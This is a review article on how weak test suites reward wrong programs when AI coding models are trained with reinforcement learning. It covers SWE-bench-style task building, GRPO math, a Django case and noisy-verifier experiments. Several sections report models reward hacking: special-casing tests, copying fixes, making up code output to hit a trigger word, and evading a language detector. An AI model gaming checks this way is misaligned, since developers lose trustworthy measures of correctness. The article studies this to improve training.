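# Weak and Incomplete Test Suites as a Source of False Rewards in AI Coding

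## How a test suite becomes a reward and how a wrong program earns it

AI models learn much of their programming skill through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the score usually comes from a test suite, a set of automatic checks that run a program and compare what it does with what it should do. A program earns the reward only if it passes every check. Because tests need no human judge, they are practical for millions of attempts. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, recommends running the tests as the main reward for fixing real software, wherever tests exist.

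Tests check only part of what a program should do, so a program can have an error that no test covers and still earn the same reward as a correct one. Researchers disagree about how much this harms further training. Some expect such rewards to slow learning without stopping it. Others think repeatable errors can cap or reverse learning, and still others doubt that any fixed test suite stays useful as models improve.

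### From a merged fix to a training task

The standard recipe was first used to evaluate models, and only later to train them at scale. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code. Users of a project report bugs and request features there in posts called issues. A developer answers with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they agree. Many pull requests also include new tests to show that the change works. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and touched the tests. They then ran each pull request's tests without the rest of the change and again with it, and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left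 2,294 tasks.

Each task puts the project back to its state before the fix. The model receives the text of the issue (195 words on average) and the whole codebase (438,000 lines on average), and must write a patch, or change to the code. The grading program then applies the patch and runs the developers' tests. At least one of these tests failed before the developers' own change, known as the reference patch, and passed after it. A median of 51 further tests check that old features still work. Only 40% of the tasks have two or more fail-then-pass tests, so in the other 60% only one test checks whether the model fixed the problem. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request modified, so it misses damage that the project's other tests would catch.

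Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, automated this method to produce training tasks for Alibaba's Qwen models. They began with 33.3 million pull requests and ended with 807,693 tasks from more than 52,000 repositories. A language model splits each merged change into the part that alters tests and the part that fixes the program. An AI agent then builds a working copy of the project and writes a script that runs the tests and reports success or failure. The script must report failure when only the test changes are applied, and success when the fix is applied too. If it does not, the agent revises it and tries again.

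The agent can meet even this condition with a script that searches the source files for the text of the fix and never runs the program. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model read each script and reject those that work this way. In their trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 built acceptable scripts for 85.0% when these text-searching scripts counted and 77.8% when they were excluded.

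The script's result then becomes the reward, one for a pass and zero for a fail, as the Qwen Team (2026) describe in *The Verification Horizon*. To be accepted, the script only has to tell apart two programs, the broken one and the developers' repaired one. A model in training will write many others, and nothing in the procedure checks how the script handles those. *The Verification Horizon* acknowledges that the tests may still not match the task as described, and Chen and colleagues found such mismatches in their own data.

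### What the reward does to the model

A pass changes nothing until a training method turns it into an update. A common one is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *OR Else* (2026) traces to DeepSeekMath, a paper on training models for mathematics. The model makes several complete attempts at the same task, called rollouts. Each gets a score called its advantage, for which *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) gives this formula:

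advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative one less likely.

In an example group of eight rollouts, two are correct, one is wrong but passes the tests, and five fail. Three rewards of 1 and five of 0 give a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484. Every passing rollout gets (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, or about +1.29, and every failure gets about −0.77. The last column below shows the result if the tests had caught the wrong program.

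| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the wrong program had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| 1 wrong but passing | 1 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| 5 failing | 0 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

(These figures divide by eight when computing the standard deviation. Some implementations divide by seven, which gives +1.21 and −0.72 and changes nothing important.)

The false reward therefore makes training push the model towards the wrong program instead of away from it, as strongly as it pushes towards the correct ones. It also reduces the credit that the correct programs would have received by about a quarter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO with a single pass-or-fail reward gives every token of a rollout (a token is a word or a fragment of one) the same value. The line containing the bug is therefore reinforced as much as the lines around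 it.

Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantage when a group's results vary little. If seven of the eight rollouts fail and one passes, the passing rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65, twice the figure above. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. One false pass on a task that the model cannot yet solve therefore turns a group that would have had no effect into one that strongly reinforces a wrong program.

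### A wrong patch that passes: the Django case

Django is a widely used framework for building websites in Python. Its `escape()` function replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes, so that a browser displays them as ordinary text. *Use Python stdlib html.escape() to in django.utils.html.escape()* (Dufresne, 2019) proposed replacing Django's own version of this function with the faster one that comes with Python. The one visible side effect was that an apostrophe became `&#x27;` instead of `&#39;`. Browsers treat the two alike.

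A second Django function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses in a text into links. The text may already contain codes, which `urlize()` has to decode before it builds the link. It used a handwritten list of five codes, which included the old code for the apostrophe but not the new one. The change that the project merged therefore altered both functions and gave `urlize()` a general decoder (Dufresne, 2019, *File unescape.patch of Package python-Django.18994*).

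This issue later became task django-11276 in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for quality. An AI coding agent called Trae changed `escape()` but not `urlize()`, so an address containing an encoded apostrophe would now go into the link undecoded. The patch passed every test. *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) exposed the gap with STING, a method that plants small faults in the reference patch to see which ones the tests miss. The paper uses a simplified version of the case to show how a suite can test a fix without testing the code that depends on it.

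Dufresne's change touched fourteen test files, and some of those tests do call `urlize()`. One gives it an address followed by an apostrophe, but the apostrophe falls outside the link, so `urlize()` only has to encode it, which the new `escape()` handles. None of the changed tests puts the apostrophe's new code inside an address, where `urlize()` would have to decode it. Changing fourteen test files looks thorough, which is part of why human screeners miss such gaps.

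### Missed mistakes and deliberate shortcuts

Trae's patch is a false positive, a wrong program that passes its tests and earns the reward. The Django suite could also produce a false negative, a correct program that fails and earns nothing. A patch could use Python's function and then convert the apostrophe back to its old code to avoid a change for existing users. Every browser would show the same page, but the tests would reject the patch because they compare the text of the codes. *The Verification Horizon* mentions cruder cases, including tests that require a typo the original developer made.

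*The Verification Horizon* divides false positives into passive and active. In the passive kind, the tests simply miss a mistake. Trae's patch appears to be passive, since the description in the Django ticket never mentions `urlize()` and a hurried human developer might have made the same omission. In the active kind, the model exploits a gap in the tests. It may read a test and write code that returns the expected answer for each tested input without implementing the behavior (special-casing). Or it may look up the original fix online and copy it. The copied code may be perfectly good, but the model is then rewarded for looking up the answer when the task was to work it out. Special-casing and copying are both forms of reward hacking, the wider class of behavior in which a model earns reward by defeating the purpose of the task.

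The reward is the same in either case because the tests check only the finished code, not how the model arrived at it. As a result, one kind can turn into the other during training. A shortcut that a model first finds by accident earns a positive advantage, becomes more likely, and may become a habit.

Software engineers met the problem in the 2010s, in research on automated program repair, with tools that had no intentions. The best-known tool, GenProg, made random edits to a faulty program, recombined the more successful ones, and stopped when the tests passed. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, called a patch "plausible" if it gave the right output on every input in the test suite, and found plausible patches for only 18 of the 55.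 Faulty test scripts accounted for the other 37. Some scripts checked only that the program had exited without reporting an error. Of the 18 defects, GenProg had correctly repaired 2. Of its 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting some of what the program did. When Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again on those defects, it found no patches. In the same year Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, ran GenProg on buggy student programs that each had two independent test suites. The median patch passed all of the suite used to build it and 75% of the other. Researchers now also use the phrase "plausible but incorrect" for AI-written patches, which sometimes remove part of what a program does too. Wang and colleagues describe a mathematics library that wrongly reported imaginary coordinates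 in a certain mode. An AI tool switched off the check in that mode, so the library then accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

### Why hard tasks yield more false rewards

How much of the reward goes to wrong programs depends as much on how often the model gets the task right as on the tests. Suppose a suite passes all correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, which makes its false positive rate 5%. That rate alone doesn't determine what share of the passing programs are wrong, which is the figure that matters for training because only passing programs earn the reward.

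Suppose 5% of wrong programs pass the tests and all correct ones do. If the model solves a task half the time, 1,000 attempts produce 500 correct programs and 500 wrong ones, of which 25 pass. Wrong programs then make up 25 of the 525 passes, or about 5%. If the model solves a task only one time in twenty, 1,000 attempts produce 50 correct programs and 950 wrong ones, of which about 47.5 pass. Wrong programs then make up 47.5 of the 97.5 passes, or about 49%. In general, if a share p of attempts are correct and a share f of wrong programs pass, the wrong share of passes is f(1 − p) ÷ (p + f(1 − p)).

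| Share of attempts that are correct | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 1% | 83% |

The suite is equally good in every row, with a false positive rate of 5% and a Youden's index (the share of correct programs that pass minus the share of wrong ones that pass) of 0.95. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% would reduce the 49% to 16%. If the rate stayed at 5% but the suite rejected a fifth of correct programs, the 49% would rise to 54%.

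The false positive rate of real test suites will vary with task difficulty, and there is some reason to think test suites for hard tasks are worse. When the Qwen Team sorted tasks by how often one of its models solved them, unclear instructions or mismatched tests were much more common among the tasks the model never solved. Some of those tasks presumably seem hard only because their tests reject good answers.

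GRPO adds to the effect by giving a pass more weight when fewer rollouts in its group pass. On the task that the model solves one time in twenty, a group of eight often has a single pass. That pass is wrong about 49% of the time, and its advantage is +2.65. On the task that the model solves half the time, a typical group has four passes with an advantage of +1 each, and about one pass in twenty is wrong. The problem shrinks as the model improves on a task, but the model also has less to learn from that task, since the advantages are all zero when all eight rollouts pass, just as they are when all eight fail.

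## The view that wrong rewards slow learning but do not stop it

A model can learn from a reward even when half of the programs that earn it are wrong. In the earlier example, the model solves the task one time in twenty, and wrong programs make up about half of the passes only because the model writes so many of them. A correct program always earns the reward, while a wrong one has a one-in-twenty chance, so training still favors correct programs on average.

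Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a mathematical account of GRPO on this idea. They conclude that errors in the reward change the speed of learning (the "rate") but not where it ends (the "fate"), provided that the verifier passes correct programs more often than wrong ones.

### From error rates to the direction of learning

The derivation takes one task and divides everything the model might write for it into good outputs and bad ones. Let b be the probability that an output is bad. If n is the verifier's false negative rate (the share of good outputs it rejects) and f is its false positive rate, Youden's index is:

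J = 1 − n − f

Perfect tests have a J of 1, and a verifier that tosses a coin has a J of 0. The chance that an output passes, whether good or bad, is q = (1 − n) − Jb, and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, GRPO's average advantages therefore come to:

good outputs: (1 − n − q) ÷ σ = Jb ÷ σ

bad outputs: (f − q) ÷ σ = −J(1 − b) ÷ σ

The gap between the average advantages of good and bad outputs is J ÷ σ. In the opening example, n is 0, f is 0.05 and b is 0.95, which makes J 0.95 and σ about 0.30. Good outputs get an average advantage of +3.04 and bad ones −0.16, a gap of 3.20. With perfect tests the gap would be 4.59, so the false passes weaken the push towards correct programs by about 30% but do not reverse it.

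The remaining step turns this gap into a change in b. An update can only favor good outputs over bad ones if the model produces both, so its effect on the odds of a bad output is proportional to b(1 − b) as well as to the gap. Converting a change in odds into a change in probability brings in the same factor again. With η for the learning rate, the result is:

rate of change of b = −η × (J ÷ σ) × b²(1 − b)²

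Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of bad outputs rises or falls. If J is above zero, the share shrinks towards zero from any starting point between 0 and 1. If J is zero, correct and wrong programs pass equally often, and training does not push the share either way. If J is below zero, wrong programs pass more often than correct ones, and training makes the model worse until almost everything it writes is wrong. A test that requires a typo from the original fix could make J negative on a single task, because it fails the correct programs and passes some that copy the typo.

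This result is reassuring for anyone training on ordinary test suites. Even if a terrible suite passes half of all wrong programs, as long as it also passes all the correct ones, its J is 0.5, well above the boundary.

### What the errors cost in training time

Late in training, when b is small and the tests reject no correct programs, σ is close to √(Jb). Solving the equation then gives a share of bad outputs after t steps of about 4 ÷ (η²Jt²), so the time needed to reach a given share is proportional to 1 ÷ √J. Halving J from 1 to 0.5 multiplies that time by √2, or about 1.41. If a model trained with perfect tests would reach some low error level in 2,000 steps, it would need about 2,830 steps with tests that pass half of all wrong programs. Rad and colleagues also give a rougher rule, that a J of 0.5 doubles the training needed, but it ignores the change in σ.

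False negatives slow learning more at this stage. If the tests reject some correct programs, rewards keep varying even when nearly every program is correct, so σ no longer shrinks and the error falls in proportion to 1 ÷ t instead of 1 ÷ t². Suppose the tests reject half of the correct programs and pass no wrong ones, which also gives a J of 0.5. By the late-stage formulas, reducing bad outputs to 1% then takes about five times as long as with perfect tests.

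The 41% figure applies only once the model gets the task right nearly every time. Before that, false positives slow learning more. When the tests reject no correct programs, a small improvement takes 1 ÷ √(J × the share of passing programs that are correct) times as long as it would with perfect tests, according to the equation. The table shows this multiple for two suites.

| Share of attempts that are correct | Relative time if 5% of wrong programs pass | Relative time if 50% of wrong programs pass |
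|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 1.43 | 4.6 |
| 1% | 2.50 | 10.0 |

On a task that the model solves half the time, the better suite barely slows learning. On a task it solves once in a hundred attempts, progress takes two and a half times as long, and progress on such tasks is slow even with perfect tests. This slowdown can therefore matter a great deal when the training budget is fixed.

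### The test on Python tasks

Rad and colleagues checked their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the pass-or-fail result of each problem's tests as correct, then flipped it at random, at rates they chose, before using it as the reward. They ran every setting five times, with 1,410 steps per run and groups of eight rollouts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate validation problems on its first attempt.

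| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The observed boundary matches the one given by the equation. The model still learned somewhat when J was 0.3, learned almost nothing when J was zero, and lost nearly all of its ability on these problems when J was only slightly below zero.

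The experiment is much weaker evidence about where learning ends. After 1,410 steps the runs were still far apart, and the setting with a J of 0.7 had achieved less than three-quarters of the gain from clean rewards. The curves would look much the same whether the noisy runs were slowly approaching the same end point or were going to level off lower. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about this.

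In the two rows with a J of 0.3, the run with false positives learned less than the run with false negatives, so J alone does not determine the speed of learning. Rad and colleagues relate this to their late-stage formulas, but those formulas predict slower learning with false negatives. The early stage offers a better explanation. If we treat the validation problems as a single task that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the gap J ÷ σ is about 1.56 with the false negatives and 0.68 with the false positives. The order reverses once the model solves the task more than half the time.

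Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) offer better support for the claim about final performance in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on arithmetic problems and flipped 20% or 50% of the verdicts on either correct or wrong answers. Moderate levels of this noise delayed training but made no significant difference to final performance.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports evidence against this view. Its experiments trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with random errors in the reward and varying numbers of rollouts per problem. More rollouts did not close the accuracy gap caused by the errors, and each increase helped less than the one before. The equation concerns more training steps, not more rollouts per problem, so this is only an indirect test of it. Still, the result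 is evidence that developers can't make up the loss just by using more computing power. False negatives did more damage than false positives in these experiments, as the equation would predict if the models already solved most of the problems.

### How many flipped rewards a model can tolerate

Evidence for this view predates the theory. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the reward on a random share of them. On those problems, every wrong attempt earned a point and every right one earned nothing. With 40% of rewards flipped, the model's score on the MATH-500 test still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, training collapsed. Flipping 40% of rewards in both directions gives a J of 0.2 and flipping 50% gives a J of zero, so these results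 fit the same boundary, although Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older method than GRPO.

Lv and colleagues' explanation of their result makes it less useful for judging weak tests. They also trained the model with a reward for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Its score peaked at 70.21%, then fell as its reasoning grew too long to finish. They infer that the model had already learned the mathematics before this stage and that the reward mainly drew out a useful way of reasoning. A model that has already learned the material can tolerate bad rewards because it needs little information from them. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with weaker reasoning, performed poorly with noisy rewards in the same setup.

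*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar split between the two families. In its experiments, the corrupted reward went to the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all of the training answers were corrupted in this way, while Llama models tended to earn high rewards and generalize less well. Rewards that are almost all wrong cannot teach a model to tell right answers from wrong ones, so Qwen's resilience in mathematics must come partly from something other than the rewards being correct. This doubt applies less to the Python experiment, because a Qwen model gained almost nothing there when J was zero.

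Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) made the most careful measurements of random noise in code rewards, in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. Each time the model encountered a problem, they reversed the test results for the whole group of rollouts with a fixed probability. Training with clean rewards raised the model's average score on 90 other problems (roughly, the share of tests its programs pass) from 48.7% to 89.0%.

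| Chance that a group's results are reversed | J | Loss against clean rewards, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 53.5 |

With so few problems and runs, the true losses could be larger. At 20%, for instance, the data are compatible with a loss of up to 2.9 points.

Plesner and colleagues give a short proof of why this kind of noise is so mild. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage into its negative. If this happens with probability r, the average advantage is (1 − r) − r, or 1 − 2r, times the clean one. At 40%, it is a fifth of its clean value but has the same sign. Errors that affect each rollout separately seem to do somewhat more harm. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the best score from about 90% to 86.4%, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 89.1%. This conflicts with Lv and colleagues,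 who had dismissed rollout-by-rollout errors as having minimal effect, though Plesner and colleagues ran only two trials with such errors.

### Correcting for known error rates

Egashira and colleagues' summary of the literature also covers *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). By their account, Cai and colleagues found that random errors caused a larger loss in mathematics performance than Lv and colleagues found, but they could recover the loss by adjusting the training method.

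Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The "backward" correction changes the rewards so that their average equals what a perfect verifier would give. It requires knowing both error rates, and it replaces each reward r with (r − f) ÷ J. A correct program passes with probability 1 − n, so its adjusted reward averages (1 − n − f) ÷ J, which is 1. A wrong program passes with probability f, so its adjusted reward averages 0. The "forward" correction reweights the terms of the update so that it points, on average, in the direction that clean rewards would give. It needs only the false negative rate, which Cai and colleagues estimate during training by having a small language model recheck rejected answers. Both corrections beat uncorrected training across their models and benchmarks, and the forward one learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues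 (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, also estimate how often rewards flip and correct for it.

Egashira and colleagues describe the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in the learning rate. This makes sense if random errors only weaken the training signal, since a larger step can compensate. But the correction cannot identify which passing programs are wrong, because the backward formula gives them all the same adjusted reward.

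### Whether a weak test suite errs at random

All of this assumes, as in the equation, that every bad output has the same chance f of passing, whatever it contains. But a test suite normally gives the same program the same verdict each time, so the Django patch that left `urlize()` unchanged would pass on every attempt. Zhang (2026) makes this objection to the noise experiments in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, arguing that random flips average out over training, but a gap in the tests keeps rewarding a particular wrong program. Plesner and colleagues also say that their noise does not represent persistent blind spots.

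The difference matters because J can be the same in both cases. A false positive rate of 5% could mean that each wrong program has a 5% chance of passing, or that 5% of wrong programs always pass and the rest never do. In the second case, a wrong program that passes always gets the same reward as a correct one, so the reward does not steer training toward the correct one.

In a fuller version of their theory, Rad and colleagues divide good outputs into distinct approaches that earn equal rewards, and they show that the approach the model uses most at the start eventually crowds out the others. The same mathematics should apply to a wrong approach that always passes the tests. If the model starts out using it more than any correct approach, it should crowd out the correct ones, even though J would still be 0.95. Errors of this kind can change the outcome of training as well as its speed, and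 Egashira and colleagues produced both stalled and collapsing runs with them.

The theory also requires the model to produce a correct program sometimes. If it never does, b is 1, the factor (1 − b)² is zero, and nothing improves. In practice, it has to do so fairly often. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct program, while a false positive rate of 5% puts at least one false pass in about a third of the groups.

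Another condition is that training omits a common penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Rad and colleagues switched this penalty off in their experiment. Their equations show that with it on, the share of bad outputs settles at a level above zero that depends on J, so noise affects the end point even if it is perfectly random.

Rad and colleagues themselves warn that test coverage is likely to get worse as coding problems get harder. They write that, in the extreme, passing the tests could become unrelated to correctness, or even a worse guide to it than chance. J would then be lowest on the tasks where the model has the most to learn.

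Even so, repeatable errors need not do much damage. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 MBPP tasks in two ways, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with about a hundred other tests per task. The original tests regularly rewarded wrong programs, but after 400 steps the model trained on them was only 0.20 points behind on held-out tasks, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the loss. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training. This may be the easiest case for a weak suite, since the tasks were short, the model was small and the runs were brief, but the errors came from real tests rather than being randomly generated.

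## The view that repeatable errors in tests cap or reverse learning

A test suite repeats the same errors, so a model can learn to produce whatever code passes. Egashira and colleagues make the strongest case that this can cap or reverse learning. In their experiments, they added repeatable errors to an otherwise perfect verifier.

### Planting errors in a perfect verifier

The experiments used decimal arithmetic, with problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can generate unlimited problems of this kind and compute every answer, so the researchers could track each model's true score alongside its reward. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They set the difficulty so that both models began with roughly 20% of answers right and reached about 90% under a perfect verifier. No problem came up twice, so a model gained nothing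 by memorizing a wrong answer to one problem, and any error it exploited had to work across problems.

Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its chance depends only on whether the answer is right. An error is systematic if its chance also depends on the problem or on what the model wrote, which means a model can learn to trigger or avoid it. They produced systematic false negatives by rejecting correct answers written in a particular format, and systematic false positives by accepting answers close to the true one or any output that contained a chosen word. The table shows the share of 500 new problems that each trained model solved, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem.

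| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain the formula marker `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
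| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers, so "delay" understates the harm in that run, at least within 500 steps. The repeatable false negatives did almost no lasting damage, because the models stopped using the format that the verifier rejected.

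The same happened in a much harsher test, in which the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. At first, almost no correct answer earned a reward. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Repeatable false positives were far more harmful. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every attempt passed, so the advantages within each group fell to zero and progress stalled well short of what training with the perfect verifier achieved.

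### Why one word capped learning and another destroyed it

A model could satisfy either the "Certainly" rule or the "python" rule by adding one word to a normal answer, but the models learned the behavior that usually goes with the word. Under the "Certainly" rule, they opened with "Certainly!" and then mostly reasoned correctly, while under the "python" rule they wrote some code and made up its output. One made-up output for the sum above was −33.054, when the correct answer is 79.637.

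Egashira and colleagues capture this difference with a measure they call conditional advantage. For a pattern t, such as a word or phrase, it is:

C(t) = average, over the outputs that contain t, of the advantage a perfect verifier would give them

In the earlier group of eight rollouts, a perfect verifier gives the two correct ones an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. A pattern that appears in one correct rollout and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of about +0.58, while a pattern that appears only in wrong rollouts has −0.58. A positive value means the pattern tends to accompany correct rollouts, so rewarding it does not push the model away from solving the task.

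To test the measure, the researchers chose about 60 three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its outputs. They trained a separate copy of the model for each phrase, with a verifier that accepted any output containing it. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Phrase that always passed | Share of outputs containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
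| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, which the model learned to repeat over and over without answering. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage but did no harm, because the model learned to solve the problems without using it. A plausible explanation is that the result depends on which way of earning the reward the model learns first. If the bad habit is common at the start, training reinforces it before the model becomes good at the task. If it is rare, correct answers become common first, and the habit then offers little advantage.

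This also explains why the verifier's initial error rate predicts the outcome poorly. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of accepted near misses, so that the verifier accepted them only on one side of the true value. The verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because the one-sided reward trained them to overestimate or underestimate. The verifier that rejected English answers had an initial false negative rate close to 1 but only delayed learning.

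The results also depend on the starting model, so the verifier alone would not have been enough to predict them. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the rule that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. But accepting near misses, which only capped the other two models' scores, made its score fall unless the accepted range was tiny.

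### How J falls as the model finds the gap

These results seem to contradict the equation from the previous section. The verifiers with planted false positives accepted every correct answer, so J never fell below zero, and under the equation wrong outputs should die out whenever J is positive. But that conclusion assumes that J stays positive throughout training. Rad and colleagues kept error rates fixed in their experiments, but they acknowledge that the rates may drift and say that their equation gives the direction of learning at each moment.

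J can change during training. Suppose 1,000 attempts contain 200 correct answers, 40 wrong ones that pass because they contain a trigger, and 760 wrong ones that fail. The false positive rate is 40 out of 800, or 5%, and J is 0.95. Training reinforces all 240 passing answers equally and makes the failing ones rarer. Once the failing answers are as rare as the triggered ones, half of all wrong answers pass and J is 0.5. When no failing answers are left, every remaining wrong answer passes, J is zero, and learning stops.

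If the ratio of correct to triggered answers stays at five to one, the model ends up correct 83% of the time. In this simplified case, the model's final error rate equals the initial share of passing answers that are wrong. For the earlier test suite with a 5% false positive rate, that share is 49% on a task the model solves one time in twenty. Assuming a constant J of 0.95 would instead lead to a prediction of eventual success on the same task.

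With repeatable false negatives, J moves in the opposite direction. For the verifier that rejected English, J started near zero and rose as Qwen switched to Chinese. As the model learns to earn more reward, it corrects this kind of error but makes false positives worse.

A falling J accounts for the plateau. For a collapse, the balance among passing answers also has to shift towards the wrong ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct output, so J cannot be negative, and they use a simplified, continuous form of training. If q is the share of passing outputs that are wrong, they show that q grows when:

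L + qB > 0

B, which is never negative, measures the difference between the changes that make the model produce more accepted errors and those that make it produce more correct outputs. L is positive if the changes that favor correct outputs over failing ones also favor accepted errors over correct outputs, and negative if they do the reverse. A strongly negative L can limit the errors. But because q multiplies B, if L and B stay the same, a larger share of errors adds to the pressure for further growth.

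In their simulations, reward and correctness both rose when q started at 10%. When it started at 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. These thresholds come from one artificial problem, but they suggest that hard tasks are most at risk because they have a larger share of wrong passes.

Moya and colleagues then produced a collapse in a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits of its answer. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong, so copying it always earned the reward. They first trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but would pass the verifier, and 40% would fail. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers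 to test problems, but only 2.2% were correct. If the model initially matched the mix of examples, J fell from about 0.57 to 0.006. The model lost almost all of its ability even though J stayed positive throughout. The equation does not predict this because some wrong outputs always passed and others never did.

The hint makes this task unusually easy to exploit, so the result is weak evidence of how often such collapses happen. They also show, more generally, that developers cannot detect the problem from pass-or-fail records alone, because the records from a run look the same whether or not the passing outputs are correct. Developers therefore need some other source of information about correctness.

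Even a small amount of accurate checking can help substantially. When Moya and colleagues checked a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to steer training away from errors, the model reached 95.2% correctness. Egashira and colleagues found that switching to a perfect verifier once every 10 steps largely removed the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required doing so every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

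### When the trigger works only part of the time

Egashira and colleagues also tried triggers that worked only some of the time. When "python" earned a false pass 80% of the time, it badly delayed training but no longer caused complete collapse. Qwen's score fell as before, then began to recover after about step 100, but stayed below its level with a perfect verifier. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word, and training went almost as well as with no errors. The near-miss and "Certainly" rules also did less damage when they worked less often.

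This is probably because a correct answer still passed every time. Once the model's other answers pass more than half the time, a trigger that works half the time earns less reward than average, and training discourages it. Training discourages a trigger that works 80% of the time only once the other answers pass more often than that, and it never discourages one that always works.

This suggests that varying the tests between attempts could make it harder for a model to keep exploiting a gap in them, although the experiment varied only the planted error and did not involve code. Suppose a wrong function fails on 5% of possible inputs, and a fixed suite of 20 inputs misses all of them, so the function passes every time. If each attempt is instead tested on 20 new random inputs, the function passes only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Code written to handle only specific test inputs would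 pass far less often.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) provides some support from logic puzzles in which a model has to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". When the verifier checked only the labels of the given examples, models learned to list each example's label without finding a rule. When the verifier also required the answer to be correct for logically equivalent versions of the task, this shortcut disappeared.

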